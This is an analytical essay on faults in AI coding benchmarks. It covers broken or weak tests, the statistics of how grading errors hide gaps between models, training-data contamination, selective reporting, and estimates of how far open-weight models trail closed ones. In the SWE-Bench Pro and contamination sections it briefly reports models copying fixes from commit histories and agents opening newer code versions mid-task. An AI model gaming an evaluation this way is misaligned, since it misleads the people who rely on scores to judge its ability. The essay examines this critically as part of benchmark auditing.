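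In other tasks, the prompt leaves out part of the job. For example, SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. The model receives only an issue about the function missing the solution 0 when the remainder is 0. The pull request that fixed this issue also fixed two others, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

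Tests can also cover too little. One task in SWE-Bench Pro, taken from the forum software NodeBB, is to let invited users register without an email address. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a February 2026 audit of 100 of the benchmark's tasks, points out that both relevant tests supply an email address. A patch that still requires one could therefore pass.

Finally, a prompt can specify behaviour that the hidden tests reject. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a task whose prompt shows a table-of-contents line beginning with one space, while the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the prompt exactly fails. The task comes from the OpenLibrary project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Tests can also require incorrect behaviour. The tests for a task from the Flipt project date from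 a version in which the operator "is not one of" behaved like "is one of", so a correct implementation fails.

Unstated details, missing requirements and misleading prompts all lower scores, while tests that cover too little raise them.

### How many tasks are faulty

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published on 23 February 2026, covered the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests enforced particular implementation details in 35.5% of the 138, and in 18.8% they checked functions that the prompt did not mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

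The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI reviewed, which were tasks that a model often failed. Tests that reject correct work make models fail, so they are overrepresented in that sample. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not review the other 362. The sample was also likely to miss tests that accept faulty work, since models usually pass those.

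Epoch AI had judged the overall error rate in SWE-bench Verified to be relatively low, but *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked every task for tests that are too strict and found more faults. The study gave two language models each task's prompt and tests, asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and flagged the task only if both models answered no. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of those that human reviewers had found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Within Verified, it flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 leaderboard entries solved but only 5% of those that at least 90% of them solved, so the measured fault rate depends heavily on which tasks are sampled.

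In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its February recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their prompts, tests and models' attempts. Software agents with access to the codebase investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

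Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so the true share could be higher. Weak tests are especially easy to miss. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review did so in only 4.1%.

Models can pass some of the 200 broken tasks. Frontier models have reached 80.3%, but the highest possible score would be 72.6% if every broken task were impossible. A model can easily pass a task with weak tests, and it can sometimes guess an unstated detail or reproduce it from training data. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. According to The Decoder, this is why Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June.

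### How grading errors shrink a gap

Suppose that a model truly solves a share p of the tasks. Let a be the share of faulty patches that the grader passes, and b the share of correct patches that it rejects. Correct patches that pass then make up p(1 − b) of all attempts, and faulty patches that pass make up (1 − p)a. Adding them gives the observed pass rate:

observed rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

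If the grader makes these errors at the same rates for two models, the a at the front cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

observed gap = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − a − b)

If a grader accepts 5% of faulty solutions (a = 0.05) and rejects 15% of correct ones (b = 0.15), the measured gap between two models is 0.80 times the true gap. Models that truly solve 80% and 50% of the tasks would score 69% and 45%, so a 30-point gap would appear as 24 points. Both kinds of error narrow the gap, because the stronger model has more correct work to reject and the weaker one has more faulty work to accept. The stronger model still scores higher as long as a and b add up to less than 1.

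A smaller gap is also harder to detect. If the gap shrinks to 0.80 of its original size and the models still disagree on the same share of tasks, detecting it takes about 56% more tasks, by the earlier formula for paired comparisons.

Datacurve estimated both error rates for SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten configurations of frontier models three times on each, and had a language model judge every patch. The benchmark's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones. At those rates, the measured gap between two models would be about 0.68 times the true gap, so a 30-point gap would appear as about 20. The tests in Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, accepted 0.3% of wrong patches and rejected 1.1% of correct ones, which would leave the gap almost unchanged.

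Datacurve has an interest in that contrast, and 30 tasks is a small sample. The 24% also can't apply to every published result, because then a model that solved every task would score only 76%, and frontier models have reached 80.3%.

On SWE-bench Verified, faulty work may pass much more often. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks, adding tests for code that the original ones never reached and tests that catch plausible but wrong patches. The average score fell by 14.6 points. The top 30 leaderboard entries average about 74% with the original tests. If the stronger tests are right, about 15 of every 100 attempts were faulty patches that passed the original tests, and at most 26 were faulty patches that failed them. That makes a, the share of faulty patches that pass, at least 0.36, and the factor at most 0.64. These figures exaggerate the problem if some of the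 new tests are too strict, and the method at first produced overfitted tests for 53 tasks.

The formula also doesn't account for which tasks have faults. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 13% of the Verified tasks that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes to fix, but 58% of those expected to take more than an hour. If two models differ mainly on hard tasks, faults in those tasks shrink the observed gap more. Suppose both models solve 90% of the easy half of a benchmark, while one solves 70% of the hard half and the other 10%. The true gap is 30 points. If a is 0.05 throughout, and b is 0 on the easy half and 0.30 on the hard half, b still averages 0.15, but the observed gap is 19.5 points instead of 24.

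### Errors that favour one model

The grader may make errors at different rates for different models. A model that has memorised the details the tests expect will have less of its correct work rejected, so its b is lower. OpenAI found a likely case in a Django task whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the prompt does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

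The calculations below assume a frontier model that truly solves 80% of the tasks and a small model that truly solves 50%. Unless the table gives another value, a is 0.05 and b is 0.15.

| Grading errors | Frontier score | Small model's score | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Same rates for both | 69% | 45% | 24 points |
| Frontier model knows the expected details (b = 0.05) | 77% | 45% | 32 points |
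| Small model knows the expected details (b = 0.05) | 69% | 50% | 19 points |
| Small model's faulty work passes more often (a = 0.20) | 69% | 52.5% | 16.5 points |

Two equally good models can also get different scores. If both correctly solve 60% of the tasks but only one produces the details the tests expect, that one scores 59% and the other 53%.

In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) found that 25 of the 98 graded milestones in the SWE-Milestone benchmark have a test that depends on a name or file path that the task does not state and an agent could not infer. Parts of the code with such a test failed in 80.6% of published runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. These tests favoured agents that reproduced the original project's names. Removing them shifted scores within individual codebases but did not disrupt the overall ranking.

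Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that strict tests can also hide a frontier model's lead. They had a language model loosen the test requirements that seemed too strict, then regraded 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 61% passed. In one task, the issue is a request for Pylint to follow a standard for where programs store their data, but the original test requires the folder for temporary cache files. None of the 30 entries' patches passed that test, but all 30 passed the loosened version.

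Two of the entries were nearly tied before the regrading:

| System | Solved originally | Solved if every regraded pass counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (large open-weight) in the Lingxi harness | 356 of 500 | 390 of 500 |
| GPT-5.2 (frontier) in mini-SWE-agent | 359 of 500 | 419 of 500 |

The gap grows from 0.6 points to 5.8. The new totals are upper limits, because a loosened test can let wrong patches through. The new Pylint test, for example, would also accept an unsuitable folder such as `/tmp/pylint`. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the language model to loosen tests that had seemed fair, 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. The harness may also explain part of the difference, since Claude Opus 4.5 gains between 38 and 48 tasks depending on which of four harnesses it used. None of the 30 entries is labelled with a small open-weight model, so it is unknown whether strict tests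 make those models look better than they are in the same way.

### What repairing Terminal-Bench changed

Retesting the same models on a repaired benchmark gives more direct evidence. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this after repairing 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 to make version 2.1. In 16 of the 28, the instructions did not match the tests. Twelve had broken since release because software packages or websites they relied on had changed, and eight had environment or resource problems. Some tasks had more than one fault.

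When a task's instructions and tests disagree, a maintainer has to judge whether to add the missing requirement to the instructions or loosen the test. Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, mostly changed the instructions in its earlier repair of the benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests, because telling a model what the tests require gives away part of the solution. They made an exception for a task about speeding up a database query. Its tests required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, so they added that requirement to the instructions.

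After Buchanan and colleagues corrected the tests for one task, the average pass rate across all the agents rose from 5% to 80%. On another task, it fell from 53% to 37%. The original grader had accepted wrong answers there because a broken installation left it with nothing to compare the output against.

Across 19 agents, each a model in a harness, scores rose by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places. Spearman's rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979), where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. This is good evidence that the faults had not seriously distorted the overall order.

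A stable ranking is poor evidence about the size of the gaps between models, because rank correlation depends only on order. If the tests accept 5% of faulty solutions and reject 15% of correct ones, three models that truly solve 80%, 50% and 20% of the tasks would score 69%, 45% and 21%. The rank correlation is exactly 1, although every gap has shrunk by a fifth.

The line that Buchanan and colleagues fitted to the 19 pairs of scores tells more about gaps:

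new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

On average, the repair widened gaps by only 4%, so a gap of 30 points became about 31. The repaired faults had therefore hidden little of the typical gap on this benchmark, even though they affected almost a third of the tasks. Five tasks account for 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks.

Individual agents' scores changed more. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points above the line, while the two weakest agents, both below 40% on the old version, lost accuracy. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and that making a hard task solvable does little for an agent that rarely solves hard tasks. In a separate test with much longer time limits, the large open-weight model GLM-5.1 solved eight more tasks after the repair. The results of two small Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion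 parameters, and of the frontier model GPT-5.4 barely changed.

The line predicts that Qwen3.6-27B and Sonnet 4.6, which tied at 59%, would score about 63.8% and 63.6% on the repaired version. Alibaba reports 63.4% for Qwen3.6-27B on version 2.1, close to the prediction. The average effect of the repair therefore gives no reason to think that faulty tests created the tie. But one agent scored more than 7 points away from the line, so Sonnet 4.6 could also score well above or below its prediction.

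Rankings on SWE-bench Verified are less stable. With the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS*, the rank correlation fell to 0.82, and counting all of Aggarwal and Hu's regraded passes would change the rank of 28 of the top 30 entries. This is partly because these 30 entries lie within nine points of one another, so even small changes reorder them. Small changes could also put a small model ahead of or behind a frontier model it ties with. A high rank correlation across a wide range of agents is therefore weak evidence about which of two agents with similar scores is better.

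## Public tasks, held-out tasks and the size of the gap

Repairing a benchmark's tests does not help if a model has already seen the answers. Most coding benchmarks come from public code, which developers also use to train models, so tasks and their solutions can end up in the training data. This is called contamination. If it raised a small open-weight model's score more than a frontier model's, the two could tie on a public benchmark and still differ clearly on an engineer's private code. An equal increase in both scores would not explain the tie. Testing both models on held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are unpublished, is one way to find out whether contamination helped the small model more.

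### How a public score can exceed general ability

The human fix for every SWE-bench task is in the project's public history, so a model trained on that history may have memorised the fix and be able to write it without working out the fault. The clearest evidence of memorisation is output that reproduces details the model could not have inferred from the task, such as the wording of a comment in the original fix.

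Developers can also train a model on near-copies of the tasks. Coding agents often learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks in a simulated environment and earns a reward for each success. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that model makers can easily raise public scores by building environments that closely mimic the benchmark's tasks, though they don't measure how common this is. A model trained this way has learned a real skill, such as fixing short, well-described issues in Python libraries, but the skill may not carry over to other work. Asking the model to recite solutions wouldn't reveal this kind of training. Inspecting the training data would, but developers rarely release it. None of the sixteen notable open-weight releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe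 that the standard definition of open source requires.

Tuning can inflate a score less obviously. A developer can test many saved versions, prompts and settings on the benchmark and keep whatever scores highest, so the highest score is partly luck. With the run-to-run noise typical of SWE-bench Verified, the best of ten equally good versions scores about 2.3 points too high on average, and the best of a hundred about 3.8. Running the chosen version again removes this excess. But versions also differ in which of the benchmark's 500 tasks they happen to suit, and the advantage from that disappears only on new tasks.

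Finally, a developer can publish only its better results. To detect this, an outside tester has to choose the benchmarks before seeing any results.

These causes should leave different traces when someone tests the model again:

| Cause | Same tasks, new run | New tasks of the same kind | Other kinds of coding work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised solutions | score holds | falls | falls |
| Training on near-copies | score holds | mostly holds | falls |
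| Tuning to the benchmark | falls slightly | falls slightly | may fall further |
| Selective reporting | score holds | holds | lower on unreported benchmarks |

A model can also score low on another kind of work simply because models differ in what they are good at, so a drop from a public benchmark to a private one doesn't by itself establish any of these causes.

Agents with internet access can also look up the fix during an attempt, even if it wasn't in their training data. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran SWE-bench Verified itself and found agents opening newer versions of the code.

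### Contamination in frontier models

OpenAI became suspicious of its results when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. It then built an automated test for memorization and ran it on three closed models: the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

For each task, GPT-5 questioned the model under test. It had the task's identifier, description, tests and human fix, and up to 15 turns to draw out details. It could change its questions after each reply and write the opening words of the model's next reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

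All three models reproduced parts of the benchmark. One Django task concerns a login function that should not query the database when the username is missing. Given part of the task description as a hint, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition added in the human fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change in the astronomy library Astropy and quoted the comment above it word for word. Given only the identifier of another Django task, Gemini 3 Flash supplied both the old and the new pattern for valid usernames, which differ only in their ending (`$` became `\Z`).

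These examples are strong evidence that the models had seen the tasks or their fixes in training, but much weaker evidence of how much this affected their scores. OpenAI did not publish a contamination rate for each model or an estimate of how many points memory had added, and a model that can recite a fix might have solved the task anyway. Memory probably adds the most points on tasks with faulty tests, where a model needs to know a name that the task doesn't state in order to pass. OpenAI ran the same test on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

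The test shows that contamination affects closed models too, but it included no open-weight models. The important question is whether contamination affects small open-weight models more. A frontier model can store more individual texts, so it may gain more from verbatim memory. But a small model may gain more from training on near-copies, if its developer spends a limited budget on tasks that resemble well-known benchmarks.

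### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on unpublished tasks

CAISI has published the most detailed comparison of open-weight and frontier models on both public and held-out coding tasks. It built PortBench, an unpublished benchmark in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes, so a model can get partial credit for an incomplete port.

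In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) compared this large open-weight model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, with three closed ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) added another large open-weight model and two newer frontier models in July. Together they give these coding results:

| Model | Kind | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | frontier | 90% | 80% |
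| Claude Opus 4.8 | frontier | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | frontier | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | frontier | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | large open-weight | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | large open-weight | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | closed, cheaper line | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified and 34 points behind on the held-out PortBench. A natural reading is that contamination or tuning raised DeepSeek's public score more than GPT-5.5's, and that PortBench shows the true gap.

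The other rows cast doubt on that reading. GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model from OpenAI, has nearly the same public score as the two open-weight models, and its PortBench score is just as low. If the open-weight models' falls of 30 and 33 points were evidence of inflated public scores, GPT-5.4 mini's public score would have to be inflated too, because it falls by 32. Opus 4.8 falls by 26 points, and although it leads GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, it is 17 points behind on PortBench. A simpler explanation is that models differ more in their ability to port whole programs than in their ability to fix short issues. Both explanations could be partly right, since OpenAI might also have trained GPT-5.4 mini on near-copies, and CAISI's figures could not show whether it did.

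The PortBench gap is too large to be chance. CAISI reports 41.7% for GLM-5.2, with a standard error of 4.5 points, and 78.0% for GPT-5.5, with a standard error of 2.6. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5.2 points, so the 36-point gap has a margin of about ±10. CAISI does not state how many tasks PortBench contains, but GLM-5.2's score probably rests on no more than about 120 independent tasks. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.417 have a variance of at most 0.417 × 0.583, or 0.243, and dividing this by the square of the standard error, 0.045², gives 120.

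CAISI ran the open-weight models on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings. It checked that it was serving them properly by reproducing the developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per parameter, apparently the precision Z.ai uses for its own customers.

The evidence for selective reporting is stronger than the evidence for contamination. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI committed to a list of nine benchmarks in advance and found V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which was roughly eight months old. V4 Pro was within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on six of those benchmarks. The gaps were 33 to 39 points on the other three, which DeepSeek had not reported: PortBench, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and a set of security challenges called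 CTF-Archive-Diamond.

The security challenges are public, so not all three benchmarks are held out. CAISI's chart also slightly exaggerates the contrast, because one panel shows the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and the other shows only the CAISI benchmarks on which DeepSeek lags. The full results are in the table.

Z.ai similarly claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored well below even the older Opus 4.6. Across all its benchmarks, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

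CAISI's next assessment, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was conducted jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute and covered only cyber skills. In it, the large model Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, whereas the best frontier models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. ExploitBench is also public, so a public benchmark can reveal a large gap.

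### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI's estimate of eight months comes from a statistical model that combines all the benchmarks. Each AI model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 gets 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro gets 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

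Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that the same three benchmarks produce most of this difference, and that two of them have further problems. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the security benchmark and estimated the rest with the statistical model, and it scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official leaderboard. The weighting supports their point. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, and for V4 Pro the security benchmark and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only benchmark in their area. PortBench is one of two in software engineering, so the three together carry about half the total weight. A different selection of subjects could easily make the lag some months shorter or longer. The objection does not apply to the PortBench scores themselves.

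CAISI ran every coding task in a simple harness with a fixed token budget, not in a product like Claude Code or OpenCode, in which developers train their models. Brand and Lambert also object that such set-ups understate what models can do. They cite Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, which has moved from the programming language Zig to Rust in a million-line change.

GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench with the simple harness, so a model can do well with it. The harness may still have lowered the weaker models' scores more. When Fan and colleagues took the file tools away from four open-weight models, the small one lost over half its SWE-bench score and the largest lost nothing. The token budget could also have limited the weaker models more. CAISI allowed a million weighted tokens per PortBench task, counting output tokens in full, new input tokens at 23%, and all input tokens, including reread text,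 at another 2%. A model that writes twice as much to reach the same result has much less of its budget left for corrections. Running PortBench with each model's preferred harness and a larger budget would show how much of the 34-point gap remains.

Brand thinks the best open-weight models are close to the closed ones in real performance, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead than that.

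### How many months behind

Studies of open-weight models often express the gap as a time lag. If an open-weight model released in June matches a closed model released in January, the lag is five months. Nearly all these studies cover the best open-weight model at the time, which is usually large.

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and noted when a closed model and an open-weight model first reached each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release in September 2024, and the large open-weight model DeepSeek R1 crossed some of the same thresholds in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The analysts collected about 110 such lags and dated each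 by the release of the open-weight model. In their results, the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since.

This is the most direct comparison of public and private benchmarks. Several features of the data could produce its ratio of nearly two to one without any contamination, so the ratio is weaker evidence than it seems that public scores overstate the ability of open-weight models.

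The two groups test different skills. The public benchmarks mostly cover school and competition mathematics, science questions and general knowledge, while the private ones include research-level mathematics, abstract puzzles and very long texts. Open-weight models might simply be worse at those. Few of the benchmarks concern programming: Aider Polyglot and Terminal-Bench in the public group, and WeirdML and a task suite from the research organisation METR in the private one. A difference between the groups is therefore weak evidence about coding.

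Faults at hosting companies could also make the gap on private tasks look larger. Testers often use outside providers that store no data to keep their tasks secret, and these providers may serve an open-weight model badly. Some closed models may also have had an advantage on private tasks, since OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and ARC's semi-private tasks are exposed to companies whose models run as hosted services.

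Looking only at the first model to cross a threshold also introduces bias. Suppose a closed model's true score is 58% and its measured score has a standard error of 2 points. The model has a 16% chance of reaching a 60% threshold by luck. If the benchmark tests four such models, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 50%. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, so the recorded dates when closed models first cross a threshold tend to be too early, and the lags too long. This bias could affect both groups of benchmarks, and it makes the absolute lags uncertain.

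In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated a shorter average lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. It combined many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measured how long the best open-weight model took to reach each level that a closed model had already reached. Epoch AI later reported an average lag of four months since January 2026.

Part of the difference comes from how Epoch AI treats ties. In the 2025 estimate, an open-weight model had caught up once its score was not significantly lower, whereas the 17-benchmark analysis required it to cross the same threshold. For example, Kimi K2.6, a large model released in April 2026, has an index score of 151.6, below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. But the uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the 155.3 scored by Claude Opus 4.6, then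 about ten weeks old. Counting ties as catching up could therefore cut a five-month lag roughly in half.

The 2025 estimate is also an average over time, and it includes periods when the gap closed completely, as when the large model Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Because the index pools its benchmarks, the average hides any difference between public and private ones.

Other estimates differ even more. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the same company's Progress Index, which keeps scores comparable over several years. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) applies Epoch AI's method to security tasks alone. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. The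 best closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones do, and the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is log₂(1.74) × 5.5, or 4.4 months.

| Estimate | Based on | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days |
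| Epoch AI, up to October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| Mozilla | METR's task lengths | 4.4 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | security tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | nine benchmarks in five subjects | 8 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

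DeepSeek V4 Pro appears twice, with gaps of 2.2 and 8 months. That difference of almost six months comes entirely from the choice of benchmarks and the testing method. Mozilla's figure of only 4.4 months also complicates the contrast between public and private tasks, because it comes from METR's suite, which is one of the private benchmarks in the 17-benchmark analysis.

The date of measurement makes a smaller difference. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

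Studies also disagree about whether the gap is growing. Cloutier and colleagues report that the time open-weight models take to catch up has roughly halved with each new period of AI development. In the latest period, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 on their set of benchmarks after 4.8 months. But they measure the time to match the first closed model of each period, and frontier companies release better models in the meantime, so open-weight models can match a given model sooner without getting closer to the newest one. They chose recent benchmarks to limit memorisation, and on these Kimi K3 scored higher than the frontier model Claude Fable 5. They still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, largely because they consider benchmarks an imperfect guide to real work and partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it.

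### Evidence on small models

There is little direct evidence on small open-weight models. CAISI's two PortBench comparisons don't include any, and the lag estimates are based on the best open-weight model available, which is rarely small enough to run on a workstation.

Scores on Epoch AI's index weakly suggest that small models are further behind the frontier than the best open-weight models are. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 on its release in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier. A lag of ten months or more would be over twice the average for the best open-weight models. But the interval for Qwen 3.5 Flash is wide, from 141.0 to 151.4, and it includes the score of GPT-5 (150.0), which was less than seven months old at the time. Also, the index measures general ability, not coding. Epoch AI lists Gemma 4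 31B but gives no score for it.

Alibaba's own results for Qwen3.6-27B give a little evidence against unequal contamination. If memorised solutions had raised this small model's score on SWE-bench Verified much more than they raised Claude Opus 4.5's, it should trail Opus by clearly more on SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI found less contamination. In fact, it trails by 3.6 to 6.2 points on every version of SWE-bench in the table. But SWE-Bench Pro is also public, and its tasks resemble those in Verified, so this comparison would not detect the effect of training on near-copies.

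Dated task sets allow a better test. SWE-rebench, for example, keeps collecting tasks from recent GitHub issues, and a tester can select those that appeared after both models' training ended. Both scores may fall on these tasks simply because they are harder, so the useful quantity is the change in the gap:

excess = (frontier − small on new tasks) − (frontier − small on old tasks)

Suppose a frontier model scores 80% on old tasks and 65% on new ones, while a small model scores 75% and 50%, so the gap grows from 5 points to 15. The small model may have memorised some of the old tasks, or the new tasks may be harder and the frontier model's real advantage larger on them. To help distinguish these explanations, a tester can add a closed model that matches the small one on the old tasks, as GPT-5.4 mini matches DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the closed model's score drops just as much on the new tasks,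 the small model's old score was probably no more inflated than the closed model's.

Such a test needs many new tasks. If each model gets one attempt per task and the two disagree on 30% of tasks, the gap between them has a standard error of about 2.4 points on 500 old tasks and about 5.5 points on 100 new ones. The difference between those two gaps then has a standard error of 6 points, so the test would reliably detect only a difference of about 17 points or more. With 1,000 new tasks, the smallest reliably detectable difference would still be about 8 points, which is more than the whole gap between Qwen3.6-27B and Opus 4.5 on any version of SWE-bench.

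## How task difficulty and length hide or reveal a gap

The measured gap between two models also depends on how hard the tasks are, even when neither model has seen them before. A task that both models always solve, or both always fail, doesn't help show which is better. If most tasks are too easy, both scores are close to 100% (a ceiling effect), and if most are too hard, both are close to zero (a floor effect).

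One benchmark can contain both tasks that are too easy to separate two models and tasks that are too hard to. Suppose two models solve the same 70 of 100 tasks and both fail another 20. Even if one model solves all of the remaining ten and the other solves none, their scores are 80% and 70%.

SvelteBench is a clear case of a ceiling. Each task is a single component for Svelte, a framework for building websites, and a test suite checks the result (Svelte Themes, *svelte-bench*). A quantised Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 5.5 both score 93.3% in the benchmark's results, while some older Claude models score 100%. *Claude Opus 4.5 Hits 100% on SvelteBench*, by davis9001, lists the nine tests behind that model's perfect score. If the nine tests are weighted equally, a model can score 93.3% with five attempts at each (42 successes out of 45) or ten (84 out of 90), but not with any other number of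 attempts up to ten.

A single faulty test could account for all the failures. The benchmark comes with a warning about "known correctness issues" in its `inspect` test, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 40% of attempts. A model that solved that test 40% of the time and the other eight every time would score exactly 93.3%. The tie between Qwen3.6-27B and Opus 5.5 is therefore almost no evidence that they are equally capable, and Opus 5.5's deficit against its predecessors is almost no evidence that it is less capable than they are.

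The tasks are also very small. One task in the later SvelteBench 2.0 is a counter that starts at 0 and has buttons to raise and lower it. In a January 2026 result from Svelte (2026), the low-cost model GLM-4.7-FlashX passed seven of nine such tasks for about three cents in total. Its headline score was 91% because the benchmark counts individual checks, and the model passed 20 of 22.

### Small differences over many steps

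Longer tasks can magnify a difference that short ones hide. Suppose that a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability r regardless of the others, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of finishing the task is then

P(success) = rⁿ

Here are the results for one model that gets 99% of steps right and another that gets 99.5% right:

| Steps | 99% per step | 99.5% per step | Gap |
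|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 24 points |
| 138 | 25% | 50% | 25 points |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 7.5 points |

The second model makes half as many errors, so it has the same chance of success on tasks twice as long. On ten-step tasks it leads by only 5 points, a gap that a benchmark of 89 tasks would usually fail to detect. The gap is largest at about 138 steps, then shrinks as both models' success rates approach zero.

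Real agents differ from this calculation in two ways. They can notice a failed test or an error message and fix the cause. If a model makes an error on a share e of its steps and repairs a share q of those errors, its effective reliability per step is

r = 1 − e(1 − q)

If both models in the table repair 80% of their errors, their chances of finishing a 100-step task rise to 82% and 90%, and the gap falls from 24 points to 9. But a difference in repair rates can also create a gap. If two models both make errors on 1% of steps, but one repairs 80% of them and the other 50%, they would finish 82% and 61% of 100-step tasks. A short task with few errors would hardly reveal that difference.

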